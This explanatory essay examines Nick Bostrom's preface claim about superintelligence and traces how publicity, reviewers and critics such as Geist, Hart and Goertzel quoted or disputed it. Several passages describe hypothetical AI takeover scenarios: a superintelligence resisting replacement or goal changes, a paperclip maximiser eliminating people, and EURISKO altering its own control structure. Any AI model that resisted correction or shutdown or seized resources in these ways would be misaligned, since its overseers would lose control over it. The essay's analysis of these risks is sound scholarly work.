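# Nick Bostrom's claim that superintelligence is "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced"

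## What Bostrom wrote in the preface and why

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher, born in 1973, who in 2014 directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. He had a background in physics, computational neuroscience, mathematical logic and philosophy, and had been writing since the 1990s about the possibility of machines more intelligent than people. Oxford University Press published his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in the United Kingdom on 3 July 2014 and in the United States that September. The book covers how such machines might come about, then the reasons to expect trouble from them, and finally what people could do in advance.

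In the preface (p. vii), Bostrom describes the book's subject, which he calls simply "this", as "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced". In the next sentence he adds that it is "probably the last challenge we will ever face", and that this holds "whether we succeed or fail". Each sentence of this preface line contains a qualifier, a word or phrase that limits how strongly a claim is made: "quite possibly" in the first and "probably" in the second.

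### What "this" refers to

In the sentence before the line, Bostrom says he is trying to understand "the challenge presented by the prospect of superintelligence" and how people might best respond to it. So the challenge is the practical one of preparing for something that does not yet exist. Oxford Martin School (2014), the Oxford institute that housed some of Bostrom's research, quoted that sentence together with the line in its launch notice, but merged the line's two sentences into one.

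Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain that matters. A slightly different definition later in the book (p. 52), which Agar (2016) quotes in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, requires the machine to outperform the best current human minds, but only across many very general domains rather than nearly all that matter. No system in 2014 came close to meeting either definition.

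Bostrom was explicit that he was not writing about existing AI. In a September 2014 interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), he described the AI of the day as mostly specialised systems that could play chess or rank search results, often better than any person, but that lacked general intelligence. Chapter 1 of the book discusses the events of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs helped to wipe a trillion dollars off the US stock market for a few minutes. Bostrom draws lessons from the episode but calls it a digression, because the threat was "fundamentally different from the concerns" that occupy the rest of the book (p. 21 of the 2016 paperback, whose page numbers run slightly ahead of the first edition's). His ranking does not cover job losses, biased algorithms or trading crashes, though all of these may be serious.

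### The argument that leads up to the line

Bostrom begins the preface with the human brain, and attributes people's dominance of the planet to a modest advantage in general intelligence. The publisher's description, reproduced on Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* page (2014), states that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, "but we have cleverer brains". In Chapter 1, Bostrom writes that humans in early prehistory needed about a million years to expand their productive capacity enough to keep another million people alive at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, after the adoption of farming, the same growth took two centuries, and in the present world economy it takes ninety minutes (p. 2 of the paperback). He traces the start of this growth to relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organisation. He concludes from this history that a small difference in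 intelligence can, over time, turn into an enormous difference in power. He says that his case does not rest on extrapolating the growth curve.

Bostrom then turns to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on human decisions than on anything they do themselves. He argues that humanity could end up in the same position if people build machines that surpass humans in general intelligence. The comparison does not require malice, since human activity threatens gorillas even though few people wish them harm. In a later conversation with Andy Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom gave a harsher precedent, the rise of *Homo sapiens*, which he said had wiped out the Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis*.

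Bostrom's hope depends on one way the analogy fails. Unlike gorillas, who did not design humans, humans would design the first superintelligence, or at least the system that develops into it. In principle, they could build one that protects human values.

Whether they could do so in practice depends on what he calls the control problem, "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do" (p. vii). In the preface Bostrom says only that this looks difficult, and he gives his reasons later in the book. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal (p. 107), so great intelligence does not guarantee good aims. Another is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping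 their goals intact and acquiring resources. In the September 2014 interview Bostrom illustrated both with a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might eliminate people because they could switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms it could use. Choosing a kinder goal does not remove the difficulty. A machine told to make people smile could take the instruction too literally and paralyse their facial muscles into permanent smiles (p. 120).

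The last step is the belief that people will get only one chance. Once an unfriendly superintelligence existed, it would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences, and then "Our fate would be sealed." It would do this because it has reason to keep its goals intact. For example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips can predict that fewer will be made if its makers give it another goal, so it has a reason to resist. In *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a 2014 review in Reason magazine, the journalist Ronald Bailey concluded that people have to work out how to control such a system before they turn it on. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reaches much the same view from Bostrom's definition alone. It considers four points at which people might still restrain a finished superintelligence, including its dependence on them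 for resources and the option of shutting it down. It finds none of them promising, since a machine that greatly exceeds human ability would foresee the attempt.

In the "sealed" passage, Bostrom asserts a permanent loss of control but doesn't say that humanity would die out. It is easy to read more into the passage, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes it under a heading that describes out-of-control superintelligence as incompatible with human life. Bostrom does take extinction seriously, as the paperclip example shows. His wider term for the danger, existential risk, covers both human extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Critics dispute several steps of the argument. Agar, for example, expects ordinary progress in AI to solve the control problem.

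### What Bostrom adds after the line

Directly after the line, Bostrom writes that his argument doesn't require AI to be on the threshold of a breakthrough, and that nobody can predict precisely when one will come. He thinks it "somewhat likely" that it will come this century. His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) was bolder and, according to its abstract, makes a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

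In chapter 1, written by 2014, Bostrom was cautious about when human-level machine intelligence would arrive but fairly sure about what would follow, which helps in interpreting the preface's qualifiers. Surveys of experts had produced median estimates of a 50% chance that it would exist by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. A 10% chance that it would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, seemed too low to him (p. 24 of the paperback). The experts also gave a median 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level machines, and a 75% chance within thirty. Bostrom thought a quick transition was more likely than they did, and that extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than a balanced one (p. 25).

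Besides hedging individual claims, Bostrom warns in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong" (p. viii). He thinks it likely that he has overlooked considerations that would invalidate some or all of his conclusions. This warning applies to the "most daunting challenge" claim as much as to anything else in the book, but Bostrom does not treat every view as equally doubtful. As Brundage (2015) points out in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Bostrom is arguing against a "null hypothesis" that people can safely ignore the future risks of AI for now, which he considers less well supported than his own position.

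### How strong a claim is it?

In the first sentence of the quotation, Bostrom ranks the challenge by both importance and difficulty. "Most important" refers to how much depends on the outcome, and "most daunting" to how hard a good outcome looks to achieve. A problem can be important without being difficult, or difficult without being important. A gas leak in a crowded building endangers many people, but someone can stop it by closing a valve. A chess problem may defeat everyone who tries it and matter to nobody else. Bostrom therefore needs separate support for each ranking, and he provides it in the preface. The gorilla comparison supports the claim about importance, because the fate of the whole species would be at stake. The control problem supports the claim about difficulty. His belief that there would be only one chance supports both, since a mistake would be permanent and nobody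 could learn from it by trying again.

The phrase "has ever faced" also limits both rankings to past and present challenges, such as ice ages, plagues, world wars and nuclear weapons. It leaves open whether a more important challenge could come later. Bostrom addresses the future in the second sentence.

Bostrom qualifies the first sentence with "quite possibly" and the second with "probably". Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence is the most important challenge humanity has ever faced and, if it is, a 60% chance that it is also the most daunting. She then thinks the first sentence, without its qualifier, has a 30% chance of being true (0.5 × 0.6). She can still sincerely say that it is "quite possibly" true, though at 1% the phrase would be misleading. She can't say that it is "probably" true, because that ordinarily means a chance above 50%. The second sentence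 is therefore the more confident of the two, even though most people who quote Bostrom quote him for the superlatives in the first.

Bostrom is surer that superintelligence will be humanity's last challenge than that it is the greatest. Judging whether it is the last mainly requires thinking about what a superintelligence could do, while ranking it as the greatest requires comparing it with everything humanity has been through, on a scale nobody has defined.

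Bostrom's choice of words seems deliberate. On p. viii he apologises for the "unsightly smudge" of hedges in his text and lists eight of them, from "possibly" and "might" at the weak end, through "probably", to "very likely" and "almost certainly" at the strong end. "Each qualifier has been placed where it is carefully and deliberately," he writes. Versions such as the one published by the consultancy Metis Strategy, in which he calls artificial intelligence itself "the single most important and daunting challenge", therefore omit a deliberate "possibly" and change the subject of the claim.

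### Why the challenge would be the last

Bostrom writes that, "whether we succeed or fail", superintelligence is probably "the last challenge we will ever face". Without the words "whether we succeed or fail", the claim is easily mistaken for a prediction of extinction. Because he includes both outcomes, he needs to explain why the challenge would probably be the last in each case.

Failure is the simpler case. If an unfriendly superintelligence destroys humanity, nobody remains to face another challenge. If it leaves people alive but powerless, they may still have troubles, but not challenges in the sense of problems whose outcome depends on how well they respond.

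Success also ends the series, but in another way, because a superintelligence that shared human values would be better than people at solving problems and would take over the ones that remained. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), published eleven years before the book, lists technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop quickly, including space travel and the elimination of ageing and disease. Epidemics and asteroids would still exist, but dealing with them would no longer be humanity's responsibility.

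This half of the claim is less secure than it looks, because it assumes that every other large problem can wait until a friendly superintelligence is available. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) advises against leaving every problem to superintelligence, since some challenges arise early and the opportunity to address others ends early. Besides a takeover by AI, its list of grand challenges includes the concentration of power, the lock-in of values, the treatment of digital minds and the governance of space. How much this weakens Bostrom's claim depends on how one counts these problems. If they are part of the challenge presented by the prospect of superintelligence, his sentence already covered them. If each is a separate challenge, people could solve the control problem and still face hard decisions.

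The phrase "probably the last" is also ambiguous. It could be a claim about what will happen, or only about what will happen if someone builds a superintelligence. The grammar favours the first reading, because the sentence has no "if". That reading makes the claim more demanding. Suppose a reader gives a 70% chance that superintelligence will ever exist and, if it does, a 70% chance that the challenge will be humanity's last. The combined probability is 49%, which is too low to justify "probably". If the first number were 80%, the result would be 56%, which is just enough.

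The context favours the conditional reading. The argument leading up to the line is about what would follow if people built such machines, and Bostrom goes on to call their arrival this century only "somewhat likely". "Succeed or fail" also seems to presuppose that the challenge arises. He never says explicitly which reading he meant. The two readings probably differed little for Bostrom, since the line sets no deadline and he saw no prospect of people ceasing to build AI. Asked in the September 2014 interview whether they should stop, he called the question "somewhat idle" for that reason. A reader who doubts that superintelligence will ever arrive can accept the conditional claim and reject the other.

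### Earlier forms of the idea

The idea that a machine could end the need for human invention was almost fifty years old when Bostrom wrote the preface. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, described it in 1965, in a passage Bostrom quotes in chapter 1 (p. 5 of the paperback). Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term Bostrom keeps for a rapid rise from modest machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", but he already recognized the control problem,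 adding the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Bostrom took up the phrase in 2003, writing in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that superintelligence "may be the last invention humans ever need to make". In the abstract, he wrote that it "would be the most important invention ever made". He hedged "last" with "may" but left "most important" unqualified apart from the hypothetical "would". In the preface, eleven years later, he hedged "most important" more than "last", using "quite possibly" for the first and "probably" for the second.

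Bostrom (2009), *Superintelligence*, was a step toward the preface. He wrote it when the website Edge asked contributors what would change everything. As he would in the preface, he opened by tracing human dominance to the brain. He wrote that superintelligence "would be the last invention biological man would ever need to make", because it would by definition be much better at inventing. He no longer qualified this claim with "may". He was as reserved about dates as he was in the book, writing that superintelligence did not seem imminent and might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries to arrive. He called it an open question whether the consequences would be good or bad.

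An undated OUP Canada catalogue entry calls the possibility of a machine intelligence revolution an extremely important topic and adds, "Perhaps it is the most important topic." This may be an earlier version of the claim. The entry's chapter list has "Roads to Superintelligence" where the published book has "Paths to superintelligence", which suggests that the entry describes an earlier plan of the book.

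The choice of noun changes the claim in these versions. A "last invention" that people "need" to make is mostly welcome, since it promises relief from further work, so Good had to add a condition for the case in which things go wrong. "Challenge" covers both cases because one can fail a challenge, and Bostrom mentions failure explicitly with the words "whether we succeed or fail". In the conversation with Fitch, he used "event" instead, saying he had wanted to draw attention to the idea that AI research, if it achieved its original ambition, would be "arguably the most important event in all of human history". There he was ranking the arrival of superintelligence, whereas in the preface he ranked the work of preparing for it.

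Bostrom calls superintelligence a challenge again at the end of the book. On p. 259 he writes that people facing the prospect of an intelligence explosion are like small children playing with a bomb, and that superintelligence is "a challenge for which we are not ready now". On p. 260, the last page of the main text, he speaks of "the essential task of our age", which Brundage takes to mean steering the development of AI towards safe and broadly beneficial outcomes. The phrase ranks this task above everything else that people now alive might work on, though it makes no comparison with earlier ages and does not depend on the challenge being the last. Brundage, who admired the book, did not go as far as endorsing that ranking, but he granted that Bostrom had shown an intelligence explosion to be worth researching today, "if not necessarily" the essential task.

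## How publicity and favourable reviews used the line

The Oxford Martin School's launch notice quotes the preface line more faithfully than most later publicity and reviews. It keeps both qualifiers and includes the sentence before the line, so readers can see what "this" refers to. The notice joins the two sentences with "and", and it adds "says Professor Bostrom", which makes a written passage look like a spoken comment. Neither change makes the claim stronger or weaker.

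The notice is undated, and its web address points to June 2014, but the text fits 3 July better. It describes the book as "released today" and advertises a lecture by Bostrom at the Royal Society of Arts on 3 July. The School's page for *Superintelligence* also gives 3 July as the hardback's publication date. Staff may have created the notice in June and published it when the book came out.

### The publisher's description and the endorsements

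The line does not appear in the description of Bostrom's book that Oxford University Press's American branch gave in 2014 to NetGalley, a site where reviewers can read books before publication. It is also missing from the Indian page for the 2016 paperback and from the shorter description that the publisher used in Australia that year.

The American and Indian descriptions both repeat the preface's points about human brains and gorillas, and end by calling the book "nothing less than a reconceptualization of the essential task of our time". That ending resembles "the essential task of our age", Bostrom's phrase on the last page of the main text. Both phrases are narrower than the preface line because they refer only to the present era, but they lack its qualifier, "quite possibly". The American description opens more dramatically than the Indian one, with questions such as whether artificial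 agents will "save or destroy us".

The endorsements are closer to Bostrom's wording. An archived copy of Amazon's US page for his book, from 11 September 2014, includes one by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell wrote that Bostrom makes a persuasive case that AI's future impact is "perhaps the most important issue the human race has ever faced". Like Bostrom, he qualified the claim and made a comparison with all of human history, but he did not mention difficulty. His subject was also broader, because "the future impact of AI" can include lost jobs and biased algorithms, which Bostrom was not ranking.

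Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, made a weaker claim on the same page. He called the problem "one of humanity's greatest challenges", which allows for others as great or greater. He then asked how to ensure that superhuman AI, if it became the biggest event in human history, did not also become the last. Tegmark uses "last" to mean disaster, while Bostrom uses it in the preface to cover success as well.

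Two other endorsements on the page do not rank superintelligence against other challenges. Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, recommended the book to people who dismiss an AI takeover as science fiction. Clive Cookson of the Financial Times wrote that "Human civilisation is at stake" and called the problem a research challenge worthy of the next generation's best mathematicians. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, repeated the endorsements by Russell, Rees and Tegmark in a news post.

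Bostrom did not use the line in his September 2014 interview either, even though it was for the publisher's own blog. He used the word "challenge" there for a technical task: finding a final goal that would truly benefit humanity, then working out how to build the first superintelligence so that it had that goal. He compared humanity to a school bus full of squabbling children, speeding down a mountain road with nobody in the driver's seat, but he did not rank the challenges it faces.

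### How the book reached a wide public

Much of the book's fame came from two businessmen. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and described AI as "potentially more dangerous than nukes." According to an old copy of the Wikipedia article on the book, it ranked seventeenth on the New York Times list of best-selling science books that month. In May 2015, The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising* introduced Bostrom as perhaps most famous for the book, particularly since Musk had mentioned it.

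Bill Gates recommended the book too. The New Yorker's November 2015 profile, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, quotes him asking how people can fail to see "what a huge challenge this is". Gates did not rank it against other challenges. The Future of Humanity Institute displayed both men's recommendations on its page about the book but left out Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons.

### Reviews and interviews that quoted it

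Reviewers and interviewers were more likely than the publisher to use Bostrom's own words, but they tended to drop his qualifiers. Ronald Bailey's favourable review in Reason credits Bostrom with a cogent case for seeing the prospect of superintelligent machines as "the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced". The quotation starts just after Bostrom's "quite possibly", which turns a possibility into an assertion. A reader who thinks the ranking has a 30% chance of being true can accept Bostrom's sentence but not Bailey's version.

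Bailey did qualify his next sentence, writing that failure would "likely" mean that AI destroys everyone. This is a different claim, about the consequences of failure, and is more specific than the permanent loss of control that Bostrom describes in the preface. Bailey also thought Bostrom too quick to dismiss merging human brains with computers as a route to superintelligence, and he doubted that rival countries and companies would all adopt Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Even so, he ended by agreeing that Bostrom had made "a strong case" that surviving an intelligence explosion is humanity's essential task of the age.

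*Nick Bostrom On The Single Most Important Challenge That Humanity Has Ever Faced*, an interview that Peter High published in Forbes on 27 June 2016, moved further from the preface's wording (High, 2016). According to High, Bostrom describes AI as "the single most important and daunting challenge that humanity has ever faced". This version drops "quite possibly", changes the subject from superintelligence to AI in general, and adds "single".

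This may not be a misquotation. The phrase appears in High's introduction, before the questions begin, and he does not give the book as its source. If he was quoting the preface, he changed it, but he may have been repeating something Bostrom told him that was stronger than the claim in print. Bostrom did make similar claims in conversation, although he qualified the one he made to Fitch, calling success in AI "arguably" the most important event in history.

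*There's a Perverse Thrill in Reading a Book*, an undated review in the online culture magazine PopMatters, uses only the second sentence. The reviewer writes that Bostrom "isn't modest" about the scale of the problem and quotes him as calling it "the last challenge we will face". This leaves out the "probably" that comes before the quoted words and drops "ever" from within them. The reviewer attributes the phrase to "Fukuyamian chutzpah", a reference to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who argued around the end of the Cold War that history might have reached its end point in liberal democracy.

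The reviewer's joke contrasts Bostrom's boldness with his admission that many of the book's points are probably wrong, but it works less well against the full sentence, which was already cautious before the reviewer shortened it. The reviewer also calls the sentence a "suitably apocalyptic entry point", a description that fits better without the words "whether we succeed or fail". The reviewer nonetheless gives the book 8 out of 10, describes it as "full of caveats and qualifications", and finds little fault with the logic of its argument. The main complaint is that Bostrom sometimes piles one improbability on another, for example when he discusses the rights of workers in simulated worlds.

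Tim Urban's long illustrated essay *The AI Revolution* (2015), on the website Wait But Why, opens with a different sentence of Bostrom's. In it, Bostrom says that people have a problem that "may be" extremely difficult, that nobody knows how long they have to solve it, and that "quite possibly the entire future of humanity" depends on it. Like the first sentence of the preface line, the remark is about how hard the problem is and how much depends on it, but it qualifies each point separately. It is also easier to defend, because it does not compare the problem with anything else in history.

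Elsewhere in the essay, Urban reported that people who understand superintelligent AI call it "the last invention we'll ever make" and "the last challenge we'll ever face". He credited both phrases to informed people in general, though the first is I. J. Good's from 1965 and the second is Bostrom's without the "probably". Eleven years later, in *Quote of the Day* (18 February 2026), a blogger in Idaho called Urban's sentence "chilling" and explained that a superintelligence would find disease, ageing and food supply trivial problems. The blogger kept Bostrom's idea that the challenge could be the last whether AI solves every problem or kills all biological life, but added that there will be "no middle ground". Bostrom had thought the extreme outcomes only somewhat more likely than a balanced one.

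The versions compare as follows.

| Source | Ranking of the challenge | "Last challenge" |
|---|---|---|
| Preface, 2014 | "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced" | "probably the last challenge we will ever face" |
| Oxford Martin School, 2014 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Reason, 2014 | "the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced" | not quoted |
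| High, 2016 | "the single most important and daunting challenge that humanity has ever faced" | not in the introduction |
| PopMatters, undated | not quoted | "the last challenge we will face" |
| *Quote of the Day*, 2026, quoting Urban | not quoted | "the last challenge we'll ever face" |

The exact wording is easy to find. Quotewise, a quotation website, prints both sentences in full, along with the one before them. The shorter versions probably result from ordinary editing, since "quite possibly" and "probably" each come just before the words a writer is most likely to want to quote.

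Bostrom has sometimes made narrower comparisons. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, recalls him telling Business Insider in 2019 that AI was a bigger threat to human existence than climate change. That claim has no qualifier, but it ranks AI above only one other danger. In 2025 he was more concerned with timing, and said of advances in AI, "It's all happening now."

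### Support without the top ranking

Miles Brundage's review in the journal *Futures* is among the most favourable, but it does not repeat Bostrom's superlatives about the challenge. Brundage called *Superintelligence* "by far the best work on these issues to date" and a must-read for anyone interested in humanity's long-term future. He thought the subject deserved research now but left open whether it was the essential task of the age.

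These views are consistent. A danger can deserve research because it is serious, reasonably likely and open to study. But calling it the essential task requires comparing it with nuclear war, pandemics, poverty and anything else people might work on, and Brundage doesn't make that comparison in the review.

Brundage also questioned how quickly a superintelligence could arise. Bostrom treats how fast a system's intelligence grows as the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the system can do most of the work of improving itself, each improvement could add to the effort behind the next, and growth could become very fast unless the difficulty rose as well. Brundage reported three reasons for caution. The researcher Katja Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly affects how fast it improves. The economist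 Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so no single project could improve it vastly faster than the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that machines might meet a "wall" of growing complexity. Brundage concluded that the book "hardly settles the issue", but he thought it would be useful even if no dominant superintelligence appeared, because it could help people design less powerful systems ethically.

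Brundage was more critical of the press. Many opinion pieces had tried to refute Musk and Gates by pointing to the limitations of existing AI, including one in Business Insider that gave seven reasons why Musk was wrong. Brundage replied that such articles often missed a key point of the book, which is that keeping highly intelligent machines safe could be hard enough to justify serious research today, even though they might be decades away. The weaknesses of AI in 2015 were therefore poor evidence against the preface line, which doesn't depend on what existing systems can do or on any particular date.

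### What Bostrom wanted the book to do

In his Los Angeles Review of Books conversation with Fitch, Bostrom said that drawing attention to the subject was only one of his aims. He also wanted to break the control problem into smaller problems that researchers could work on, and to give people a more realistic picture of the future so that they could set priorities more wisely. The line about humanity's "most daunting challenge" can help draw attention, but it doesn't identify any of those smaller problems.

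Bostrom told Fitch that he considered the first aim achieved. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on the theory of AI, credits the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and, "more importantly", Bostrom with bringing long-term concerns about AI safety into the mainstream media. Musk had given $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, and most of it had by then gone to 37 projects. According to Brundage, $1.5 million of it was for a centre led by Bostrom. The preface line probably had little to do with this success, since Musk, Gates and the publisher all promoted the book without it. In the later *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Raskin asked whether he felt like a rock star, and Bostrom answered that people did occasionally recognise him.

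Once the subject had gained attention, Bostrom no longer thought it needed more alarm. "Panic is not what we need," he told Fitch. He wanted talented researchers to take up the technical work, and AI developers and safety researchers to become a single community. He worried that developers who felt they were being treated as villains might unite and deny that there was any risk. He said this had not happened, but that preventing it remained a priority.

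## How critics used the line and what they object to

In its 2015 profile of Bostrom, The New Yorker reported that many prominent AI researchers, a group he hoped to win over, found his basic views implausible or thought them a distraction from the technology's near-term benefits and moral dilemmas. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Critics mostly argued with the book's ideas and did not address the line in its preface, but Edward Moore Geist, a historian with a nuclear security fellowship at Stanford University, quoted it in his first sentence.

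### Geist's review

In *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?*, a review for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Geist (2015) calls Bostrom's book "astonishing" and its thesis "alarming". He quotes Bostrom's claim with the "quite possibly" that Bailey dropped in Reason, but he applies the claim to "intelligent machines", which can include self-driving cars and military drones as well as superintelligence. The difference matters to Geist's argument because he considers superintelligence technically implausible but thinks that much simpler AI could threaten human survival.

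Geist concludes that Bostrom offers "a solution that will not work to a problem that probably does not exist". The problem is superintelligence, and the solution is to give it human-friendly values that it will keep however powerful it becomes. Geist bases both judgments on the history of AI.

Geist begins with the General Problem Solver, a program that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell developed in the late 1950s. A user described a starting point, a goal and the permitted moves, and the program looked for moves that brought it closer to the goal. Simon and Newell hoped that a few powerful reasoning methods of this kind would lead to machines more intelligent than people. The program could solve logic puzzles and prove theorems in geometry, but it was bad at practical problems, which people can seldom specify completely. Simon and Newell even tried to program it to improve itself, which Geist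 calls almost certainly the first attempt at a self-improving reasoning machine. In 1976 Drew McDermott of Yale dismissed it as "a particularly stupid program for solving puzzles".

In the 1970s Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford concluded that AI researchers had wrongly concentrated on reasoning methods. He thought a program's power came from its knowledge, and that "almost any inference method" would do for drawing conclusions from it. Geist infers that a machine could not become superintelligent just by refining its reasoning methods, because it would also have to learn about the world through the same slow cycle of experiment and failure as human researchers. He faults Bostrom for suggesting that a superintelligence might work out a great deal about the world from a few elementary facts. This is a serious objection to an intelligence explosion that lasts hours or days. It is a weaker objection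 to the preface line, which includes no claim about speed, although a slower rise would give people more time to notice trouble and respond.

Adding knowledge can also slow a system down. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had shown that even simple-looking systems for representing knowledge could, in the worst case, need exponential time to answer a query. If each extra fact doubled the time, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more facts in the same time. Geist concluded that additional processing power and data will always bring diminishing returns. He thought that neural networks, the technology behind the AI advances of the 2010s, had the same trade-off between how much a system can represent and how efficiently it can use what it represents.

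These results support a weaker conclusion than Geist draws. They describe the hardest cases, and a system can do well on ordinary ones without solving those. People work under the same limits and, as Geist notes, get by with fallible rules of thumb. He also accepts that the limits don't prevent human-level AI. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires that a machine be much better than people, not that it reason perfectly. To rule that out, Geist would have to show that returns diminish too sharply above the human level for any machine to get that far, and the results don't establish where returns diminish that sharply.

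Geist's last historical case is EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could change its own concepts and even its rules for discovering new rules. In 1981 Lenat used it to enter the national tournament of a war game in which each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. He had never played the game, but he gave the program the rules and it tested designs in simulated battles. Experienced players laughed at its fleet and then lost to it. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a completely different strategy. Lenat claimed 60% of the credit because most of the program's original ideas were useless and he had to weed them out. He also had to stop it from making harmful changes to its control structure, and he eventually limited its ability to modify itself.

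From this, Geist argues that a machine would struggle to keep its goals intact as it became more intelligent. Greater intelligence involves inventing new concepts, and translating a goal into new concepts can change its meaning. He expects "rapid goal mutation", probably towards something like the biological drives to survive and reproduce. If he is right, Bostrom's plan to build in friendly values fails, but the challenge also becomes more daunting. Geist expects goals to drift even in systems at or below human level, and a machine that came to value survival would have its own reason to stop people switching it off.

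Therefore, only his claim that the problem probably doesn't exist counts against the preface line, and he makes that claim with varying strength. "Probably does not exist" might leave a 20% or 30% chance that it does, so a reader could still accept "quite possibly". Elsewhere he calls superintelligence "a practical impossibility", which leaves almost no chance.

Geist does compare superintelligence with other dangers, arguing that the resources Bostrom wants for AI safety research would do more good if spent on existing existential risks, such as nuclear weapons. He adds that AI could make those risks worse without being smarter than humans, and gives the example of submarine-hunting drones that the US military's research agency was developing. The comparison directly challenges Bostrom's ranking, but it depends on the earlier argument that superintelligence is implausible.

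In August 2015, Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* presented the review as a rebuttal, although Geist had written that Musk and Bostrom were right to take AI's ethical and policy implications seriously. Geist also wrote that researchers had struggled to build machines that showed "much evidence of intelligence at all", and one of his newest examples was a program that had taught itself Atari games. Later progress has made that part of his argument outdated.

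Geist later worked on how to prepare for more capable AI. He co-authored Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, which argues that humanity can realise the benefits of AI only if people "retain meaningful agency" and the world's competing powers remain stable enough to make that possible. He also remains interested in the limits of machines, and RAND's *Edward Geist* page lists a 2025 work whose title begins *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*.

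### The objection that superintelligence is too remote

Other critics thought superintelligence was too distant to worry about. Etzioni wrote that many researchers placed it "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The philosopher Luciano Floridi said nobody had any idea how to begin engineering it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks compared the worry to seeing more efficient car engines and concluding that "warp drives are just around the corner".

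Robert Hart collected these remarks and replied to them in *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (Undark, 2017). He pointed out that Bostrom says in his preface that the argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough being near. According to Hart, the argument rests on the logical possibility of an intelligence explosion, which few people deny, and on the need to think ahead when the consequences could be so great.

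Hart's reply, like Brundage's earlier reply to critics in the press, answers Brooks's charge of false urgency. It is less effective against Floridi, because preparing for a machine that nobody knows how to build could be wasted effort.

Hart's defence rests on logical possibility, which does not show that superintelligence outranks every other challenge. A danger with a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity and one with a one-in-a-hundred chance are both logically possible, but nobody would rank them equally. To support "quite possibly the most important", Bostrom needs to show that the risk from superintelligence is comparable to the risks from nuclear war and pandemics. He did offer more than logical possibility, including the expert surveys in chapter 1, so Hart's defence leaves out some of the evidence that would most help it.

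*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes up a similar dispute in answering a critic named Fearon, who asks how anyone can define something that people cannot yet conceive of. It replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk. The paper also cites the many leading experts who signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Their agreement is better evidence than logical possibility, but it doesn't support Bostrom's superlative, since they called for making the risk a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war.

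*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) relies on the historical record instead. It counts "exactly zero instances" up to November 2025 of the process that Good described and Bostrom modelled, and finds that no system had shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human help. An intelligence explosion might happen only once, so the lack of an earlier one is weak evidence that it won't happen. The lack of smaller examples is stronger evidence, because machines would probably show some ability to improve themselves before they could do so explosively. But this evidence concerns the systems of 2025, and Bostrom did not say when superintelligence would arrive.

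### Possible or likely?

Two years before Hart wrote, Ben Goertzel objected in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015) that Bostrom argues that disaster is possible and then writes as if he had shown it to be likely. Goertzel does not quote the preface line, and he is not sceptical about the technology. He leads an open-source project to build general AI, and he expected machines to reach human level within one or two decades and surpass it soon afterwards.

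Goertzel reduces Bostrom's case to three claims: many possible minds would be far more powerful than people and indifferent to them, the machines that people actually build will be such minds, and these machines will probably harm people. He finds the first claim hard to dispute and the third hard to assess, but thinks the argument depends on the second, and that Bostrom needs to show how likely it is. The orthogonality thesis doesn't show this, because it describes only which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist "in principle". Goertzel remarks that thermodynamics also allows, in principle, a person's head to turn into a robotic three-headed chicken. He thinks the argument should address which goals are likely in machines that people have designed and taught, since those machines would not be a random sample of all possible minds.

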